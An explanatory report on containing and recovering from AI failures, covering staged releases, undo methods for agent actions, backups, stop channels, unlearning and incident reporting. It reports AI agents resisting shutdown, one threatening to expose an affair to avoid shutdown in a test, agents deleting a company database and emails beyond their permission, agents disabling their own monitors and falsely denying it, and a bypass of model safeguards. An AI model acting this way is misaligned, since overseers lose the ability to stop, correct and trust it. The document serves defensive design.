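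Anthropic suspended the public release after three days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon test, which suggests that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

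The restricted stage was poorly suited to finding that weakness. Project Glasswing's partners needed the hacking skills that Fable 5's safeguards were designed to block, so they mainly tested the model. Anthropic did test the safeguards separately, partly by having outside researchers spend more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat them. But a developer that plans to release a model with safeguards also needs a stage in which ordinary users try the two together.

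OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol included safeguards. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave the model to about 20 partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company wanted to learn whether the safeguards would constrain misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. The public release began 13 days later, on 9 July (Quartz, 2026).

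In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that selected organisations got access first so that they could address vulnerabilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers would follow "in the coming days". If a serious flaw still takes two weeks to patch, a head start of a few days leaves most of the patching unfinished. OpenAI partly dealt with this by limiting Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

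Internal use of a model is also a release stage, and it can cause harm outside the company. OpenAI used Astra internally for weeks before launch. The model that broke into Hugging Face was also unreleased, so a release plan should include containment from the first internal test.

### What stages can miss

Some harms appear only when a system is used by many people or for months. In the earlier hiring simulation, for example, most applicants got no interviews once every firm used the same model. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o episode, in which OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

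A developer can keep a small random group of users on the old version for several months after the full release and compare them with everyone else. This may reveal harms that develop slowly in individual users, but not a harm that affects both groups equally, such as a job market in which every employer makes the same mistakes. Widening access in several steps helps if the harm grows with the number of users, because the team may see it when 25% of users have the new version, before everyone does. Nobody can rule out a harm that begins only near full use, so the old version should stay available. Going back still gets harder once users are attached to the new one.

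A model that recognises tests could behave well in them and differently after release. A staged release partly addresses this, because the first users are doing real work and the model's actions have real effects. The developer should give these users the ordinary product, since a special test account or unusual instructions could reveal to the model that the stage is a trial. A model with a backdoor could still pass if nobody in the first group uses the trigger, but limiting what the model can access offers some protection even then.

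Early users can also differ from later ones. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations are with people in a mental health crisis, and a new version gives dangerous advice in one in 1,000 of those conversations. That is one conversation in 50,000 overall, so a release to a random 1% of users, with 100,000 conversations a day, would produce about two cases daily. A release to employees and enthusiastic volunteers might produce none. Random selection avoids this problem but exposes vulnerable people to an untested model, so specialists should first test it with simulated crisis conversations.

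Competitors may catch up while a developer works through its stages. Anthropic predicted in May 2026 that other companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. On 26 June, less than three months after Mythos Preview's restricted release, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, while producing about a third as much text.

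A head start still helps defenders after a rival catches up, because the flaws they have fixed stay fixed. But a company that delays a release on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a good argument for common rules. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI accepted the government's restricted preview as a short-term step but does not want it to become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from many people, including defenders. A restriction is harder to justify once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, because it then does less to slow them and still leaves most defenders without the tool.

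## Building rollback for actions and models

A staged release limits how many people a faulty system reaches, but it doesn't repair what the system has already done to them. Repair is much easier if someone has already built a way to undo the system's actions. Five methods are common, but none can undo everything.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a trip that needs five bookings: a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. Suppose an AI agent books the first flight and the Berlin hotel, then finds that the train is full.

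| Form of undo | How it works | What happens when the train is full | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Save the state before acting, and reload it after a mistake | The agent's own files go back to how they were, but the airline and the hotel keep their bookings | Anything outside the saved system |
| Transaction | Prepare every step, then make all of them take effect together or none | Nobody has bought anything, so there is nothing to cancel | Steps at companies that don't take part in the transaction |
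| Saga | Pair each step with a later step that compensates for it | The agent cancels the hotel, then the flight | Cancellation fees and lost time |
| Delayed execution | Hold each action for a set time before carrying it out | The agent withdraws the flight and hotel requests while they are still waiting | Mistakes that nobody notices before the hold ends |
| Rehearsal | Try the steps in a copy of the system, or ask for a preview | The agent learns that the train is full before it buys anything | Problems that arise only in the real run |

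A travel agent of this kind can rarely book a flight, a hotel and a train in a single transaction, so it usually has to use a saga, rehearsing the bookings first where the companies allow it.

### Cancelling in reverse order

In a saga, each step T has a compensating step C. When the third step fails, the sequence is

**T₁ → T₂ → T₃ fails → C₂ → C₁**

The agent works backwards because later bookings often depend on earlier ones. It can handle the full train as follows.

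1. Before each booking, record the cancellation terms and the deadline.
2. After each booking, save the confirmation number somewhere outside the agent's conversation.
3. When the train booking fails, look for another train or a bus that fits the rest of the trip.
4. If there isn't one, cancel the hotel, check that the cancellation went through, and then cancel the flight.
5. If a cancellation fails, try again, and then give a person the confirmation number and the deadline.

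Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then can't book the train, so the trip has to be cancelled. If cancelling the flight costs $200 and cancelling the hotel is free, the failure costs the traveller $200. It would have cost nothing if the agent had booked the hotel first, the train second and the flight last. Steps that are expensive to cancel should therefore come as late as the plan allows, although the price of the flight may rise in the meantime.

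Chang and Geng tested language models on four planning problems rather than on the travel system. Two of the problems changed partway through. In one of these, a driver was collecting wedding guests from an airport when an accident slowed traffic. DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which the driver set off for the airport after 13:00, although he had already arrived there by 12:40. An agent that loses track of its actions cannot cancel them correctly, so the record of them belongs outside the model, where SagaLLM keeps it.

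Chang and Geng report that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but their results include a schedule from OpenAI's o1 that got everyone to the wedding on time. These case studies do not measure how often a rollback succeeds.

### What a snapshot leaves out

Many agent systems save checkpoints, snapshots from which an agent can resume its work. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 347 tasks on each of five such systems. They restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for mismatches that could change the task's outcome.

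| System | What a checkpoint saves | Runs where needed state was missing | Runs where restored parts came from different moments | Runs where repeated work came out differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | 86% | 0% | 66% |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agent memory | 95% | 0% | 80% |
| Hermes | Project files | 73% | 69% | 63% |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | 82% | 72% | 79% |
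| E2B | A whole virtual computer, including running programs | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Leaving parts of a system at different points in time after a restore can mislead an agent, even if each part is correct on its own. Suppose an agent fixes a bug, tests the fix and records a pass. After a later mistake, the user restores the files from before the fix, but the agent's notes still contain the pass. The agent may then treat the broken version as tested and release it. Restoring the files and notes together avoids this, as does repeating every check after a restore.

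These percentages count unsafe conditions, many of which would have done no harm. They can't be used to rank the systems, because each one saves at different moments. Saving the whole computer removed two of the problems but took more storage and time, and it could not cover anything outside it. In 16% of the E2B runs, something external that the saved state relied on had changed before the restore.

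### Actions that happen twice

If the travel agent reloads a snapshot from before it paid for the flight, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated bank, using the coding agent Claude Code with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The agent repeated an outside action in all 10 trials where it was restored to a snapshot from before that action, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore.

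The bank guarded against duplicate payments by rejecting any second request with the same reference number. This works for ordinary software, which resends exactly the same request. A language model writes the request again from scratch and may invent a new reference number, which makes the second payment look like a separate one. None of the 12 agent frameworks that Zheng and colleagues surveyed guarantees that an outside action happens only once.

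An agent can also pay twice without any restore if a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this fault in 2,880 pairs of runs with two small Llama models. Without the fault, the agents succeeded in 83.5% of runs. When the confirmation was lost, they succeeded in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials.

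The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. On the three tasks where the service checked the key, duplicates disappeared, and success on a wire transfer rose from 65% to 100%. Over all 12 tasks, the duplicate rate fell only to 45.4%, because half of the services had no protection against repeats. An operator should therefore test that a service checks the key before letting an agent retry payments.

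The two experiments together suggest that the surrounding software should create the key, because a restored agent may make up a different one. The software should base the key on the approved purchase, such as "trip 17, outbound flight", and store it where a rollback cannot erase it. If a service doesn't accept keys, the agent should check whether the booking exists before making it again.

ACRFence is a proposed log that would sit between the agent and its tools. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. If the request repeats an earlier one, the log would return the stored answer without acting. If it differs in substance, such as in the recipient, the system would block it until someone explicitly approved a new course of action. Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes.

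### Transactions and rehearsals

Inside a single database, a transaction gives a stronger guarantee than a saga. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent make its changes but keeps the transaction open until the user has seen the result. The user then makes the changes permanent or discards them, but other people may have to wait for that decision.

GoEX can instead ask a language model to write a command that reverses the change. Nobody has to wait, but the command may be wrong, so GoEX tests it first. It builds a small mock database in an isolated environment, runs the action and then its reversal, and shows the user the outcome. The mock database won't contain a row that a colleague adds later, so a command could pass the test and still erase that colleague's work, as it did in experiments by Waghmare and Sufi.

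For actions that can't be undone, GoEX limits the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read email but not send any. Patil and colleagues describe a working design but do not measure how often it succeeds in undoing actions.

STRATUS, from researchers at IBM and the University of Illinois, applies a similar idea to repairing cloud services. If a repair makes the service worse, STRATUS undoes it before trying another, so failed repairs don't pile up. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two sets of tests. That comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of undoing failed repairs. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, the evidence for practices like this comes mainly from test environments, and only one study covers agent applications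 in production.

A rehearsal also needs a real separation from the live system, which the test area in the Claude Code deletion lacked.

### Why the agent should not be the undo

Telling an agent about its mistake and letting it clean up would be simpler than rollback. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested this in *SecondChance* with 129 mistakes that agents had made in simulated phone, banking and office tasks. They restored the state just after each mistake and asked 12 models to continue. To recover fully, a model had to fix the mistake without damaging anything else, finish the task and tell any customer involved about the error.

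The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered fully in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with repair instructions. Most models did no better when told that an error had occurred, or even where it was. Some of these mistakes were beyond repair, but even among the 57 with a proven fix, there were 12 that no model repaired in any run. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that even the strongest had only a limited ability to restore an earlier state.

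Finishing a task is also poor evidence that the original error was repaired. In one group of tests, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own check left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. A team therefore needs a separate check for leftover damage.

Dokme and colleagues also looked for when each mistake became permanent. In all nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, it was the mistaken action itself. Even an excellent repairer would be too late to undo mistakes like these, so the snapshot or hold has to be in place before the agent acts.

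### What PocketOS got back

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, describes how an AI agent wiped the company's database in nine seconds. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, sent one request to the company's hosting provider, Railway, that deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume (a unit of disk storage). The newest separate backup was three months old, and more than 30 hours later Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the rest.

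Railway did recover the data. Abdelwahab reports on the company's blog that PocketOS is running again with all its data, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) adds that Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters such as a data-centre fire. The recovered data probably came from these backups, though the article doesn't confirm it. PocketOS was still down for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

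Railway already had a way to undo this mistake. When a customer deleted a volume through the website, Railway held the deletion for 48 hours. But the agent had found a long-lived access token in a file and used it to call Railway's API, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour hold to the API. A hold has to be part of the deletion itself, because an agent may use a route that its designers never expected.

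The hold must also last long enough:

**holding period > detection lag + response time**

Forty-eight hours is enough time to notice a missing database, which stops the business within minutes, but not a deleted archive that nobody opens until the end of the month. Some actions, such as sending an urgent test result, can't wait, so they need a check beforehand instead.

### Backups that survive the agent

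PocketOS's ordinary backups failed because the same request could delete both the data and the copies. At least one backup should therefore need a login that the agent doesn't have and can't find. To test this, a team can list every password and token on the machines the agent uses, including forgotten ones, and check whether any could delete that backup. The television production that lost its edit in October 2026 would have lost only about a day's work if it had kept a daily copy that the agent couldn't reach.

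A backup also has to work, and people have to know that it does. Replit's agent misled Jason Lemkin about whether his data could be restored, and Railway plans to change an interface that made backups look unavailable. A team can avoid relying on an agent or interface for this information by practising a restore every few months. It can load the backup onto a separate machine, count the records, check the date of the newest one and time the whole process. The measured time belongs in the recovery condition as the time to act.

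Finally, the team must keep backups for long enough. It isn't quite sufficient to keep them for longer than the detection lag, because the last clean backup may date from well before the fault began. To be sure of having one, a team needs

**retention ≥ detection lag + response time + time between backups**

Railway's *Backups* gives the company's three schedules, which show how much the last term matters:

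| Schedule | Railway keeps each backup for | Longest delay that always leaves a clean backup | Most good work from before the fault that the backup could lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 5 days | 1 day |
| Weekly | 27 days | 20 days | 7 days |
| Monthly | 89 days | 59 days | 30 days |

The delay here runs from the start of the fault to the restore. A customer who has only daily backups and discovers a corrupted table ten days after the fault has no clean copy left. With all three schedules, they could use a weekly backup. Restoring that whole backup would erase at least ten days of genuine work, so it is usually better to load it separately and copy back only the damaged records.

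### Returning to an earlier model

A model's behaviour depends on its standing instructions, safety filters, tools and the software that runs it, as well as on the model file. To be able to roll back a model, a developer needs to save all of these together and keep enough computers available to run them. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to bring back the previous version of GPT-4o.

The best way to keep an old version of a model ready is to keep using it. If 1% of users stay on it after a release, the developer can tell whether it still works with the current tools. The developer should also check that the old version can read notes and customer records written by the new one. If the new version fixed a security flaw, going back could reopen the flaw, so the fix should be available separately from the new version.

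Rolling back a model changes only what the system does next. Suppose an insurer's model summarises 5,000 claims a day, and an update gets 1% of them wrong. Staff notice after 20 days and restore the old model. This prevents 50 new errors a day, but the files already contain 1,000 wrong summaries among the 100,000 written since the update, and the insurer may have refused claims because of them. If every summary is labelled with the version of the model that wrote it, staff can use the labels to find those 100,000, have the old model redo them, read the ones that differ, and reopen the affected claims.

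The fault can also pass into other models. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and removing the visible errors from that text may not prevent this. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, though generally only when both models had started from the same base model. The researchers found that harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. If a developer has trained a new model on output from a faulty model with the same base, the safest course is to restore a copy saved before that training.

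### Removing a fault by unlearning

Sometimes every version the developer kept has the fault. Retraining from scratch is expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour.

Unlearning often only hides the knowledge it is meant to remove. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest, which could not be guessed from the ones used in retraining. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge must still have been in their weights.

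In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a method that works better. They first trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. Its answers changed, but a little further training restored the unwanted ability. They then added random noise to a copy of an unlearned model's weights and trained the copy on the unlearned model's answers. At the strongest setting, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on clean data, using 60% to 80% as much compute.

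Those compute figures come from small models and artificial language and arithmetic tasks, so they may not hold for a leading model. Even if they do, thorough removal saves less than half the compute needed to retrain from scratch. A method that uses less compute may be enough for a hosted model that only its developer can train, provided the developer repeats the test after every later round of training. It is not enough for an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain it.

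Unlearning also requires the developer to know what to remove. If a model has a backdoor and nobody knows the trigger, the developer has no target for the training. It then needs a copy of the model saved before training on the poisoned text, so it should keep some early training checkpoints for years, along with a record of which data the model had seen by each one.

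## Stopping a running system and carrying out the recovery

Backups and saved models only help if people use them in a sensible order. An engineer who reloads a backup too early may erase the only record of what the agent did, and one who reloads it while the agent is still running may have to do it again. IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, guidance from an association of privacy professionals, recommends adapting the plans that security teams already use for break-ins. Once someone knows of a failure, the work has six steps, each with a choice:

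| Step | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop | Shut the whole system down, because nobody yet knows how far the fault extends | Remove only the permissions involved, because people depend on the rest |
| 2. Preserve evidence | Copy the logs and the system's state first, because repairs can overwrite them | Start repairs at once, because harm is continuing or a backup is about to expire |
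| 3. Find the extent | Check every action since the fault began, because a sample can miss the one person in danger | Check a sample, because a full search would take weeks |
| 4. Restore | Reload everything from a clean copy, which also removes damage nobody has found | Correct only the damaged parts, which keeps the good work done since |
| 5. Notify | Tell people immediately, while they can still protect themselves | Wait for the facts, because an early report may be wrong |
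| 6. Return to service | Resume once engineers have fixed the known fault, because every day without the system has a cost | Wait for further tests, because the first explanation may be wrong |

The steps can overlap. Notifying a regulator can wait until step 5, but people in danger should be warned before anyone starts copying logs. IAPP advises dealing with the immediate damage first and then pausing the system. That order is right when a patient is about to take a wrong dose, but when an agent is deleting files, stopping it is the way to deal with the immediate damage.

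### Full shutdown or fewer permissions

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how hospitals should review AI failures, includes five example cases. In one, a hospital's AI assistant drafts a repeat prescription for methotrexate and tells the patient to take it daily instead of weekly, which is dangerous. The patient's records are incomplete, and the assistant relies on a wrong instruction on a pill bottle from elsewhere.

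Suppose also that the assistant drafts 400 prescriptions a day, and that staff could write only 150 without it. A full shutdown would leave 250 patients a day waiting, some of them for drugs they can't safely miss. The hospital could instead block the assistant only from prescribing high-risk drugs, which make up 40 of the 400, and staff could easily write those by hand. But this is safe only if the fault is limited to those drugs. An assistant that relies on wrong information from outside the hospital could make the same kind of mistake with an ordinary antibiotic.

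Narrowing permissions is therefore better when staff understand the fault and can enforce the limit from outside the system. A full shutdown is better when nobody knows the cause, or when the agent holds passwords that nobody can list. The hospital could also combine the two by shutting the assistant down for an hour while pharmacists check recent prescriptions, then restoring the parts they have cleared. Wang and colleagues conclude from the incidents they collected that users need more controls like this, between handing over a whole task and doing it all by hand.

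Someone has to be allowed to make this choice quickly. IAPP suggests asking whether employees know who can decide to pause operations. A hospital could let any pharmacist block one type of prescription and let the manager on duty order a full shutdown. Whoever stops the system should get a list of unfinished jobs, since an agent that stops halfway through moving records may leave some duplicated and others missing.

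### From evidence to return

Mui and colleagues list what a hospital should save after an AI failure: the input, the output, the user's role, the clinical context, the version of the model or tool, what the interface showed, and any logs. The version matters because the supplier may update the model the next day, and then nobody may be able to reproduce the mistake. Pausing a program and copying its memory preserves more than switching it off does. If there are no logs, the hospital should treat that as a fault to correct.

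IAPP recommends finding the extent of a failure by checking the systems that feed the faulty one and those that use its output. For the methotrexate error, staff would look for other patients with records from the same source and call any pharmacy that had already dispensed a daily dose.

Before the system returns to use, IAPP calls for documented tests aimed at the harm that occurred. Mui and colleagues suggest a fixed software check on how often a patient takes methotrexate and a pharmacist's review of high-risk repeat prescriptions. Each correction needs a named owner and a deadline. The hospital can also bring the assistant back for some uses and leave others to people. Mui and colleagues have so far applied their scheme only to the five example cases, and two of the researchers classified those cases identically. Their agreement shows that reviewers can agree on a label, but not that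 such reviews prevent repeat failures.

### Why a stop command can fail

Summer Yue, the Meta director whose OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 of her emails, says she had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and then wait for her approval (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, which means replacing older messages with a summary to free up space, and her instruction was lost in the process.

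At 6:00 pm, she asked what the agent was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the deletions continued until she reached her computer.

OpenClaw had a stop command, but it halted a run only if the whole message was "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt", according to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the record of a later change to its code. None of Yue's messages matched, even though two began with "stop". The record does not mention her case, but this rule is the most likely reason her messages failed. About two days later, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognised more phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that".

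A longer list helps, but a frightened user may still type something that isn't on it, such as "stop deleting my emails". According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, the software normally passes other messages to the model, which reads them at its next step. To end a background process, the user has to ask the agent to do it.

### A stop that does not depend on the agent

A stop message that goes through the agent works only if it reaches the model in time, the model interprets it as an order to stop, the model prioritizes that order over its task, and the tool that ends the work functions. If each of these four steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the stop would work about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The real figure is probably lower in an emergency, because an agent that needs stopping has often already misread or lost an instruction.

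The first three conditions no longer apply if the stop doesn't require the agent to read anything. The fourth is much safer to rely on if the agent can't change the tool that stops it, since an agent with broad access could accidentally disable that tool while tidying up code.

Another reason to keep the order out of the agent's sight is that an agent can't threaten someone into cancelling a shutdown it doesn't know about. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts a test in which Claude 4 could read a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

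Together these points lead to one requirement:

**the stop must work through a channel that the agent neither reads nor controls**

An operator can stop a running agent by ending its process from a separate account, cutting its network connection, or revoking its access to the service it is acting on. Revoking access is often the most thorough option because it also blocks any helper agents that use the same login. It doesn't cancel requests the service has already accepted, so someone must check the queue. If Yue had been able to revoke OpenClaw's access to her mailbox from her phone, she wouldn't have needed to run to her computer.

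An operator can also give the agent access that expires every five minutes unless a separate system renews it. To stop the agent, someone only has to prevent the next renewal, though the agent may keep working for up to five minutes. However, a fault in the renewal system also stops agents that are working properly, which might be unacceptable in an intensive care unit.

The team should test whatever stopping method it uses on an agent in the middle of a long task, with helpers running, and measure how long it takes for all changes to stop.

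### Whether models resist being shut down

In tests, some AI models have worked around a functioning off switch, which an ordinary machine doesn't do. The usual argument for expecting this is that a system can't finish its task once it's switched off, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. Thorstad objects that a system may also have goals that weigh against avoiding shutdown, such as respecting what people want.

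In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models bypassed a shutdown to keep working on maths problems. Of the 13 models whose results Thorstad gives, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

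Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers made clear which instruction took priority and explained how to comply, all three models they tested stopped resisting, even when told that a newer model would replace them. Palisade had found that clearer wording did not always stop the resistance. Still, both groups think the models were mainly trying to complete their task, and neither claims to have found a wish to survive.

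Thorstad also points out that the tests covered a single task in which nobody could be harmed, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He is right that the tests are weak evidence of how a model would behave in a catastrophe. But the motive makes little difference to someone trying to stop an agent, because an agent that carries on to finish its task does the same damage as one that acts to preserve itself. Clear instructions are easy to give and worth giving, but they aren't always enough, since the software lost Yue's clear instruction.

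A later test found much lower rates in more realistic work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office and engineering tasks that they could complete by taking a shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or moving another team's budget. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those runs. This result doesn't contradict Palisade's numbers, because it includes shortcuts unrelated to shutdown and some versions of the tasks permitted the shortcuts.

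The shortcuts became 15.7 percentage points more common when the approved way to finish the task was blocked. Interrupting an agent creates a similar situation, so it may help to give the agent an approved way to end early, such as saving its work for a person to finish, as long as the outside stop works even if the agent doesn't use it.

Giving a second AI model the job of stopping the first may not be safe either. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a study by Potter and colleagues in which models acted to preserve another model. It also cautions that a model's choice to keep running in a test does not prove that it has a motive to preserve itself.

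### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI's own work that the company disclosed in October 2026. On 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Its instructions had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor during a job that involved copying code from another project, then denied doing so to the programmer. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with the monitoring switched off.

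*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes these as routine coding jobs. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the agents' behavior, and it has not established whether they followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. The ban on chat messages makes the first case look like excessive obedience. The false denial in the second case is more worrying, although an agent can be wrong about what it has done.

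The cases weaken earlier evidence that ordinary monitoring can catch agents that misbehave. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by an AI evaluation group, included 25 incidents in mid-2026 in which an agent had both exceeded its task and deceived someone. No agent in the listed incidents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so ordinary monitoring could have caught them all.

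If an agent disables its monitor, failures take longer to detect, and if it then denies doing so, investigators may look in the wrong place. The monitor should run under an account that the agent can't edit, and a second system should pause the agent if the monitor's reports stop arriving. During a recovery, staff should establish what happened from records that the agent could not have altered, and treat what the agent says as a lead to check.

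### What organisations do after an incident

The broadest evidence on responses comes from Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. They gathered 9,705 entries from three collections of AI incidents, used a language model to extract the reported responses, and classified 6,893 of the entries. An existing classification of safeguards from MIT did not cover everything they found, so they added four categories:

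- corrective and restrictive actions
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial

These additions made up about 37% of the labels in two of the collections and 42% in the third. Depending on the collection, 77% to 81% of the classified entries contained at least one. Safeguards designed in advance are therefore only part of what follows a failure. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying information that regulators, courts and the public need.

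The study can't show which responses work, because each entry relies on one media article and a reported response may be only a promise or a piece of advice to users. Reporters are also more likely to hear about a lawsuit than about an engineer restoring a database, so the shares reflect news coverage more than recovery work.

### Plans for the most capable models

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out an early plan for handling a frontier model that turns out to be dangerous after release. It proposed that developers prepare a range of responses, from restricting particular users or features to withdrawing the model. It also recommended that they keep control over access, maintain a dedicated response team, and agree with business customers in advance that the developer may take such steps. Such an agreement gives a customer like a hospital time to arrange a substitute,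 and makes it harder for customers to argue against a shutdown during an emergency. The plan does not work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

Governments need plans too, since a failure can involve several companies or an AI system that nobody admits to running. In an exercise such as RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants rehearse the decisions, but they don't test whether a system can be stopped. To test that, a developer would have to withdraw a model from real customers, perhaps for a few minutes when few people are using it.

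### Reporting deadlines

Developers that sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commit to reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the deadlines for a first report, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
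| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must also report when it reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the response so far, while the root cause analysis can come later. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

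California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Even the shortest of these deadlines, two days, is far too long for containment. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and the two days don't start until somebody knows about the incident. A report to a regulator can also fail to reach the people who can repair the damage. In the Medicare case, a five-day limit would have required a report by 17 August 2026, 24 days before OpenAI emailed the agency. But under the EU Code, that report would have gone to European officials, who could not repair an Australian website. Developers need a separate duty to warn whoever can fix the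 damage.

Reporting can still prevent the next failure. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own records and find intrusions it had missed. A regulator that receives reports from several companies may also recognise a fault they share, even if each has seen it only once. Without a duty to report, a company can say nothing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites. After the discovery, the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

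The Code warns that the information needed for an incident report may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of the incident, so developers have to start collecting it beforehand. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, which may let investigators connect a new failure with an old one.

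## Slow failures that remove the ability to change course

Stop buttons and incident reports help only if somebody notices an incident, and some failures never produce one. An organisation may hand work to an AI system one task at a time, saving money with each handover. The people who used to do the work leave or get out of practice, and other software comes to rely on the AI system's output. Going back gets more expensive every year, until the organisation would lose more by withdrawing the system than by putting up with its faults.

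Suppose an insurer has 40 trained claims assessors when it starts using an AI system to decide claims. Eight assessors leave each year, and the company doesn't replace them because the system covers their work. Recruiting and training one replacement would cost $50,000, and undoing each year's new software connections would cost $200,000. The cost of returning to human assessors therefore rises by 8 × $50,000 + $200,000 = $600,000 a year.

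Suppose also that the system refuses some valid claims, and that going back would save the company $2 million in lawsuits and lost business after subtracting what the AI system saves.

| Years since the start | Trained assessors left | Cost of going back | Benefit of going back | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
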